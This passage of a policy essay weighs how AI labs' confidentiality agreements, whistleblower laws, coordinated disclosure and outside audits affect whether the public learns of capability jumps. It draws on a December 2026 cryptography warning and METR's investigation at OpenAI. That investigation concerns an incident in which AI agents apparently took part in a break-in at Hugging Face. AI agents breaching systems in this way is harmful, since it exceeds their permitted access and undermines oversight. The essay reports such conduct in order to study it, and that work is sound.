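### What reached the press

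The same laws also affected news coverage. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, tracked 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. Companies headquartered in the three states received about 0.24 more press articles per quarter than expected from the comparison group, a rise of roughly 6% on the average of 3.9. More articles cited employees or anonymous sources, and the increase came from negative stories, especially about legal trouble, crime and corporate responsibility.

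Coverage of earnings, revenues and other financial matters didn't change. Holstead and colleagues had expected this because the laws did not free employees to reveal proprietary business information. An AI model's unpublished test scores are closer to that kind of information than to a harassment complaint, so a law that frees staff to report misconduct probably wouldn't lead them to disclose the scores. The study can't show whether staff would publish the scores if they had no duty of confidentiality, because none of the three states removed that duty entirely.

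The study has only one year of data from before California's law. It also assigns each company to the state where it is headquartered, although many of the company's employees may work elsewhere.

### Whether money buys silence or reports

The closest parallel to the labs' use of equity comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined firms accused of misstating their finances. According to Fortune (2017), the sample was 663 firms that faced litigation between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these firms granted 14% more stock options than firms not accused of wrongdoing. Among the accused firms, those without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one.

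Like lab staff who own shares, employees with options lose money if they expose something that lowers the share price. But the firms didn't grant options at random. A fast-growing company might grant more of them and also have happier staff. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan called its evidence "largely circumstantial".

There is stronger evidence that paying people to report wrongdoing works. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and typically keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. After three appeals-court decisions increased the financial incentives in some parts of the country but not others, courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits.

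The Justice Department investigated cases in the affected areas for 36.5% longer on average, and more of them ended in settlements. This suggests that rewards did not attract the baseless claims critics expect. Whistleblowers were also no less likely than before to raise the problem inside the company first.

More than a third of the whistleblowers said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower's long-term income fell by about $6,500 a year, compared with an expected reward of about $140,000. However, they inferred income from the typical income in the person's neighbourhood, so they would miss a pay cut if the person didn't move.

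Legal protection is harder to evaluate than rewards, and promising it may backfire. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation appeared to discourage reporting, possibly because they remind people that retaliation happens.

### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies and summarise the results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies that used these systems more actively by one standard deviation had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

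These results are only associations. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, so good management might explain both the reports and the smaller legal bills. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a high number of reports as proof of a bad company. If frontier labs published their counts, as AIWI wants, a lab with 200 reports might be safer than one with five, because its staff might trust the reporting system more.

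The study found no sign that active internal reporting systems led to more reports to regulators. An AI lab with a good internal channel might therefore fix problems without the public hearing about them.

### How an agreement delayed a report about D. E. Shaw

Investigators rarely identify anyone whom an NDA kept quiet, but the SEC did in *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), an order against a New York investment firm that managed about $109 billion. The firm's contracts forbade staff to give outsiders any information that could reasonably be expected to harm it, with no exception for voluntary reports to the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.

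| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | SEC Rule 21F-17 takes effect |
| April 2015 | The SEC brings its first case over a restrictive confidentiality agreement, against another company |
| March 2017 | D. E. Shaw emails staff that they may talk to regulators |
| April 2019 | It adds this right to its employment contracts |
| June 2023 | It adds the right to its exit release, during an SEC investigation |
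| September 2023 | It agrees to pay a $10 million penalty |

The SEC knew of one former employee whom the contract and release had "initially discouraged" from talking to its staff about possible violations. The word "initially" suggests that the person did eventually talk. The SEC didn't disclose in its order how long the delay lasted, what the person reported, or whether the report started the investigation. D. E. Shaw settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

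The firm sent its 2017 email in response to SEC cases against other companies, so penalties against some companies can change how others treat their staff. But the firm then took more than six years to correct the release, which people signed when they had money at stake. A lab could also publish a generous whistleblowing policy while leaving older restrictions in its contracts.

In its September 2024 orders penalising seven other companies, the SEC said it had not determined whether any affected employee had declined to talk to it, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

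Nobody seems to have measured whether the penalties led to more reports. The total number of tips is a poor guide. The SEC received about 24,980 in fiscal 2024 and about 27,000 in 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. But Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent about 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Everyone else sent about 11,000, the same as the year before.

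Holstead and colleagues briefly recount an older case that involved a warning to the public. Jeffrey Wigand had signed NDAs with the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and later recorded an interview about the health risks of cigarettes for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The company sued Wigand for disclosing information about his time there, and CBS shelved the interview in 1995. CBS broadcast it in February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had published testimony that Wigand gave in a separate lawsuit. The agreements delayed the broadcast by a few months, partly by making CBS afraid of a lawsuit, even though Wigand was willing to talk.

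### Would the same results hold at AI labs?

The studies are most relevant to complaints about how a lab behaves. A researcher who sees managers ignore a safety rule is in much the same position as an employee who sees fraud or harassment, and loosening the contract would probably lead to somewhat more complaints. Warnings about a model's capabilities differ from these complaints, and most of the differences suggest that the same legal changes would affect them less.

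One reason is that the three state laws let people talk about unlawful conduct, and building a more capable model is lawful. Rewards wouldn't help much either. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A warning about lawful research leads to no penalty, so the whistleblower would get no reward.

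Journalists can check a claim of harassment against emails and other witnesses, but they can't check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028, so newspapers have less reason to print it. Cancelling an NDA would also change little, because contracts mostly allow researchers to share such forecasts already. Test scores are easier to check, so a law that let researchers publish them could have a larger effect than any these studies found.

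High pay can discourage lab researchers from speaking out, but it can also make speaking out easier. The $140,000 expected reward in the False Claims Act study is only about three months of the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic engineers. Unvested shares also make silence more attractive to lab researchers than it was to most workers in these studies. But someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford a lawyer and a long time without work.

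Researchers who can easily find another job should be less afraid of dismissal, and so less constrained by their contracts. The average whistleblower in a small sample of 89 took about a year to find a new job, but a sought-after AI researcher would probably need much less time. This advantage is smaller for researchers who want to keep working on frontier models, because only a few companies train them and all of those companies worry about leaks.

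Holstead and colleagues found that press coverage increased mainly at companies with large workforces, where a leaker is harder to identify. Anthropic has thousands of employees, but only a small group may have seen a particular result, so a researcher in that group would be easier to catch and more cautious. However, the increase occurred only at companies that already attracted a lot of media attention, as frontier labs do.

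Someone who warns job seekers about a bad employer has little reason to fear that the warning itself will cause harm, but several lab insiders feared that technical leaks would. This difference in motive also points to a smaller effect at the labs.

The studies' percentages are averages over thousands of companies or millions of reviews, so they can't predict how many researchers would disclose a capability jump. Even a small change in willingness to speak could matter, because one researcher with a convincing test result might be enough to alert the public.

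## Can a warning reach the public without exposing secrets?

Several insiders who raised alarms about AI wanted the technical details to stay secret, so a right for every researcher to publish everything would go further than many of them want. The public needs to know that a model has improved sharply, roughly how much, what it can now do, and whether anyone outside the lab has checked. A competitor wants to know how the lab did it. A lab could in principle announce the improvement without revealing the method, but it has reasons, some of them good, to keep both secret.

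### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in some widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins and private messages secret online. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced this in a joint statement on 5 December but withheld their methods.

By then the US government had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks began in the summer. The labs told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

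| Date in 2026 | What the labs or the government disclosed | Who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Unexpectedly fast progress towards breaking encryption | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another federal body |
| 28 July | Two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, in detail | Everyone |
| 30 November | Anthropic's research on lattices, the mathematics behind newer encryption standards | Everyone |
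| 2 December | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use | Everyone, but without the names of the affected systems |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | Everyone, but without methods or exact dates |

If a researcher had published a working attack in August, criminals and foreign governments could have used it before anyone replaced the weak systems. A confidentiality agreement that prevented publication would have benefited the public.

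But people could prepare without knowing the details of the attack. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight large technology companies backed the faster move the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

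The warning could perhaps have come sooner. The NSA's notice gives a bank that wants to finish by the end of June 2027 about seven months. A notice in early September would have given it ten. The government may have needed the autumn to confirm the findings and write guidance, but outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the labs also withheld the dates of their discoveries.

The lack of detail also caused trouble. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complained that officials had not named the affected algorithms and that, as Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy. Those experts risked losing access to further information if they talked. Within two days, one engineer had inferred a likely target from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance, and a well-known security writer had heard much the same from a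 source. They may be wrong about the target, but nobody published an attack, so the secrecy protected the method better than the target.

Soghoian worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can knock important systems offline. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts spent the week urging calm.

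Anthropic published its lattice research in detail two days before the NSA's notice, so outside cryptographers could assess it. By 4 December they had judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten those systems. Nobody could offer similar reassurance about the secret findings without having seen them.

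Full publication was easier in that case, and also in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a finding endangers, instead of treating everything from an unreleased model as equally secret.

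Goldwasser, a cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, supports holding back details while people fix the systems. But she warns that nobody can assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few labs. Two labs found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Secrecy may therefore delay others by months, which is only useful if somebody uses that time to prepare.

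People also kept this secret much better than they keep most news about unreleased models. Confidentiality agreements may have helped, but a researcher who understood the danger had good reason to keep quiet even without one.

### Copying, racing, false alarms and trust

Most capability jumps don't provide a ready-made attack, so labs need other arguments for keeping them secret. The most obvious is that rivals could copy them. Suppose a lab tries 20 ways of improving a model and one works. A rival that learns which one worked can skip the other 19. Even a hint, such as the news that the jump needed no extra computing power, would narrow the search. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' cryptographic work.

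A score reveals much less. If the lab announced only that its new model can handle research projects ten times as long as its best public model can, rivals would learn that such a jump is possible but not which of the 20 ideas to try. Knowing that the search can succeed would still help them. For information between a score and a method, Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying public release. A lab could tell auditors and regulators at once which earlier models a new one came from, and tell the public a little later. It could also describe its use of computing power only in broad terms.

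News that one lab is ahead could also speed up a race. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have deployed. A lab with such a policy could treat news of a rival's dangerous model as permission to relax its own standards.

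That is a serious problem, but secrecy is a poor solution to it. Labs announce their leads when it suits them, and researchers move between labs, so rivals probably learn more about each other than the public learns about any lab. Homewood and colleagues also point out that a published review could slow a race by showing a lab that its competitors are taking precautions. News of a jump would do less damage if it came with news of the safeguards.

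If many researchers were free to announce capability jumps, false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there are 1,000 such researchers, and each has a 1% chance per year of mistaking an ordinary result for a jump and going public. That produces about ten false alarms a year. If there are also two real jumps that year, and someone announces each of them, only two of the 12 alarms are real, and people would soon stop listening.

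These figures are invented, but any reasonable figures would show the same problem, because real jumps are rare. An independent check helps a lot. If a reviewer confirmed both real jumps and caught nine of the ten mistakes, two of the three remaining warnings would be real. But the reviewer would need to see the evidence, and secrecy keeps it from almost everyone who could check it.

The argument about trust is harder to answer. Researchers share half-finished results and admit mistakes because they expect colleagues to keep them private. If anyone at a meeting might publish what was said, managers would invite fewer people, and fewer people would notice a danger. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern that companies might avoid examining their own practices closely if they had to publish whatever they found.

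This is a good argument against letting each employee decide what to publish. It is much weaker against requiring the company to report, because then nobody has to betray a colleague. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management.

### Who would learn what, and who could stop it

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to tell the public about a jump in AI capability without revealing the method behind it. Some are already law or in use. The proposals differ most in who decides what the public hears.

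| Design | Who sees the details | What the public learns | When | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a regulator | The regulator, in summary | Usually nothing | Every three months in California; within days for serious incidents | The law itself keeps them private |
| Regular public reports on internal models | The lab, with more for regulators and auditors | Roughly how far internal models are ahead | After a big change, or every 90 days | The lab, unless a law requires publication |
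| Coordinated disclosure | Government agencies, then those who can fix the problem | A warning, perhaps with details later | When defenders have had time to prepare | The lab and the government |
| Outside audit | The auditor, and the lab's board | Conclusions and some evidence | Weeks or months after the audit starts | Often the lab, under its contract with the auditor |
| Confidential staff interviews | The auditor | Combined findings that name nobody | With the audit | The same as for the audit |

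### What labs must report about internal models

California's SB 53 requires large labs to publish a framework that explains how they review risks before using a model extensively in-house. The labs also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries.

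The EU has a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. A lab that follows it describes how it has used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on their severity.

These rules give officials some information about internal models, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal deployment a lab should disclose. California's rule also leaves a gap because the lab sends summaries of its assessments, and a lab that has not yet assessed a new model has nothing about it to summarise. In the hypothetical San Francisco case, where a lab used a much stronger model for five weeks without the promised assessment, the state could receive a quarterly summary that didn't mention the model.

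Charnock and colleagues propose a public report in general terms and a detailed private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They prioritize four questions. The most relevant to a capability jump is how much a lab's internal models differ from its public ones in important areas, such as hacking. The others cover safeguards, the behaviour the lab watches for, and how much of the training process human experts review.

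The hypothetical lab could warn the public without helping a rival build its model. It could disclose, in two sentences, that an internal model completes AI research projects about ten times as long as the recent trend predicted, and that staff have used it since a given date.

A lab would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Reporting significant changes matters because, on a 90-day schedule alone, a jump halfway between two reports would stay hidden for 45 days. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow by about 30% in those 45 days.

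However, the lab would decide what counts as significant, and Anthropic's 30-day promise on internal models has the same weakness. A measurable trigger, such as a doubling of the time horizon since the last report, would give labs less room to delay, though METR has found that horizons are getting harder to measure.

Nobody outside the lab could easily check the report either. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to lie, because a false written record could cause them legal trouble later. That seems fair for outright lies, but a lab could still understate a jump in capability by choosing a test on which its old and new models both score nearly 100%.

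### Telling the government first

Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it, gives them time, and then tells everyone. Applied to dangerous AI capabilities, it would work in four steps:

1. A lab or an outside researcher finds the capability and reports it to a single government office.
2. That office checks the report and passes it to the agencies responsible for the threat, such as health agencies for a biological one.
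3. The agencies and affected companies prepare defences.
4. The public learns about the capability, in as much detail as is then safe.

The cryptography case followed roughly this path, although the labs told at least two federal bodies. The last step was the weakest. Security researchers often give a software company a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. The public knows of no such deadline here. Anthropic and OpenAI described "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which leaves it unclear who had the final authority to decide.

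A deadline would matter even more for a jump in general ability. Publishing a software flaw is fairly safe once the company has repaired it, but no similar repair would protect society from a model that does AI research ten times faster. Waiting until the defenders are ready could therefore mean waiting for ever. The government would need to name a specific danger that waiting would reduce, because otherwise the delay would mainly prevent public debate.

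Governments also have their own interests. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Soghoian argues that the official process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no evidence that the NSA delayed this warning to exploit the weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that it went public sooner than even the companies expected.

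The two sides may also disagree about what happened. VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this line of research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputes such accounts. VandeHei also described the NSA's reviews of unreleased models as something like "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If that is right, officials can learn of a capability jump and act on it while the public hears nothing. Telling the government is therefore a way to manage a danger, but it leads to a public warning only if something forces disclosure.

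### Auditors who see secrets and publish conclusions

Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and publish an opinion without publishing every invoice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for frontier labs. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, runs an institute that promotes such audits, so he isn't a neutral judge of them. The proposal is still the most detailed attempt to make a conclusion public without revealing the secrets behind it.

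An auditor would interview staff and see how a lab trains its models, divides computing power and makes safety decisions. The most sensitive material could stay on the lab's premises, where only part of the audit team would read it. The board, executives and, in some cases, a regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. The lab could correct factual errors but should have no influence over the conclusions.

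Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor gets more access and the audit covers the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A lab determined to hide a model could therefore, for now, probably hide it from its auditor.

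However, most labs don't seem to be hiding their models from auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have refused to give METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026, but Charnock and colleagues note that all four granted it.

Audits create risks, because each person who sees a secret can lose or steal it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for two decades, but few of those companies held anything as valuable as a frontier model. Labs can record which files a reviewer opens, split the work so that nobody sees everything, and keep documents in a supervised room. They can also limit what they share, but each limit makes the audit's conclusion less reliable.

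Timing is a bigger weakness if audits are meant to provide early warnings. Even the most thorough audit that Homewood and colleagues suggest would happen once a year, and at the latest rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold between reviews. Brundage and colleagues would add continuous monitoring and extra reviews after events such as releases or serious incidents. They also want a finding to expire when the facts behind it change. A capability jump inside the lab should also trigger a new review, because otherwise the public could be relying on a reassuring audit of last year's model.

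### What METR could see and publish at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good test because OpenAI invited the auditors and there are published terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

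METR had also published its view of what an investigation like this needs, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised. The table compares those needs with what METR got.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run one of them, but not the internal model mainly responsible |
| Complete records of what the models did | About 285 records at first, and about 1,300 by the end |
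| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

METR couldn't use the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had cut off access to it after the incident. The original plan gave METR two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. METR praised the company's openness.

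Senator Blumenthal's office was more critical, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided only one week of data. The claim about the data is roughly accurate, since the agreed period ran for 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records METR reviewed came from the last seven. "Dictated" seems too strong, because six of the seven agreed questions closely matched ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for only the seventh.

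But the agreement excluded three of METR's other topics: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, which is what the public most needed to know.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms of METR's work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. On the cover, METR declared that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

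That declaration is a valuable safeguard because it lets METR's readers know that a company edited what they are reading, whereas OpenAI's old exit agreements stopped people from revealing that they had promised to keep quiet. The redactions seem to have limited METR's findings less than the choice of questions did, since a company that can rule out a question in advance doesn't need to redact the answer.

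METR also wrote that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions, but an auditor that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it isn't paid. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. A legal duty to admit auditors would help more, since a lab couldn't then respond to criticism by refusing access.

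The investigation also came too late to be a first warning. OpenAI and METR agreed on it eight days after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, and METR published four weeks after that, which is quick for so much data. But an auditor who arrives after the announcement can only add detail to what the public already knows. Finding an unannounced jump in capabilities would require someone with regular access before anything went wrong.

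METR's later assessment of Anthropic came closer to that. It changed several forecasters' minds even though most of the key evidence was redacted, presumably because they trusted METR to have read that evidence properly.

### Confidential interviews with staff

Interviews with employees can reveal things that documents may not, such as that half a research team is frightened. They could also solve a legal problem for insiders like the researcher in the hypothetical case, who needed the lab's consent before telling an outside evaluator almost anything. A lab could give that consent in advance, in its contract with the auditor, for any employee the auditor asks to interview. The researcher could then describe the jump, the score and the missing assessment without breaching the confidentiality agreement or having to prove that anyone broke the law.

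The auditor would learn all this during the interview, and the public would learn a general version when the audit was published. The lab could still withhold that version if the audit contract allowed redactions, but it would have to remove a finding that its own board had probably read.

Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a practical obstacle to reviews. An employee who expects a manager to see the interview notes will give the official answer. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room and never give the company individual answers. Anonymity is still difficult when few people are interviewed. If METR had reported that one of the nine researchers it spoke to had raised an alarm, OpenAI could have narrowed the source to those nine people.

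A short anonymous survey would be safer and would give the public useful information. An auditor could ask 200 researchers whether the lab's best internal model is much more capable than outsiders probably assume, and publish the percentage who agree. That percentage would not reveal methods or scores. Anthropic already surveys its staff about what its models can do, but an outside auditor could choose the questions and publish a result that is inconvenient for the lab.

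Survey answers are still opinions, and staff might exaggerate to attract attention or play down a jump to protect their shares. An auditor who can also see the test results could notice either. If 70% of researchers reported a large jump but the test scores hadn't changed, the auditor would know to look for a problem with the tests, the survey answers or both.

An audit can't work if people think talking to the auditor is risky. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's investigation, a cautious colleague would want written permission before answering an auditor's questions.

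### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX's promise may matter most, because its subsidiary xAI has revealed less about its internal rules than the other labs.

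A promise to hire an auditor can mean very little, because even a review of documents would count. In the least demanding option that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself. The company then publicly acknowledges the review and delays nothing, whatever the result. In their most thorough version, the accountants work with AI specialists and examine the models themselves. The company publishes a summary and postpones some decisions until it complies with its own rules in key areas.

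Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies should have chosen their auditors. So some companies may sign contracts before they know what the auditors will have to check, although they could amend the contracts later.

To allow warnings about capability jumps, the contracts would need to cover models that a company doesn't plan to release. Many auditors would start with products, because products have customers who can sue. Such an audit could leave out Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily but the company never meant to release.

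The contracts would also need to settle what an auditor may publish without permission. METR already had the right to describe the general terms of its work at OpenAI. A slightly broader right would let an auditor publish one more sentence saying whether the company is using a model substantially more capable than any it has released. If the company can veto that sentence, it will still decide when the public learns about the model.
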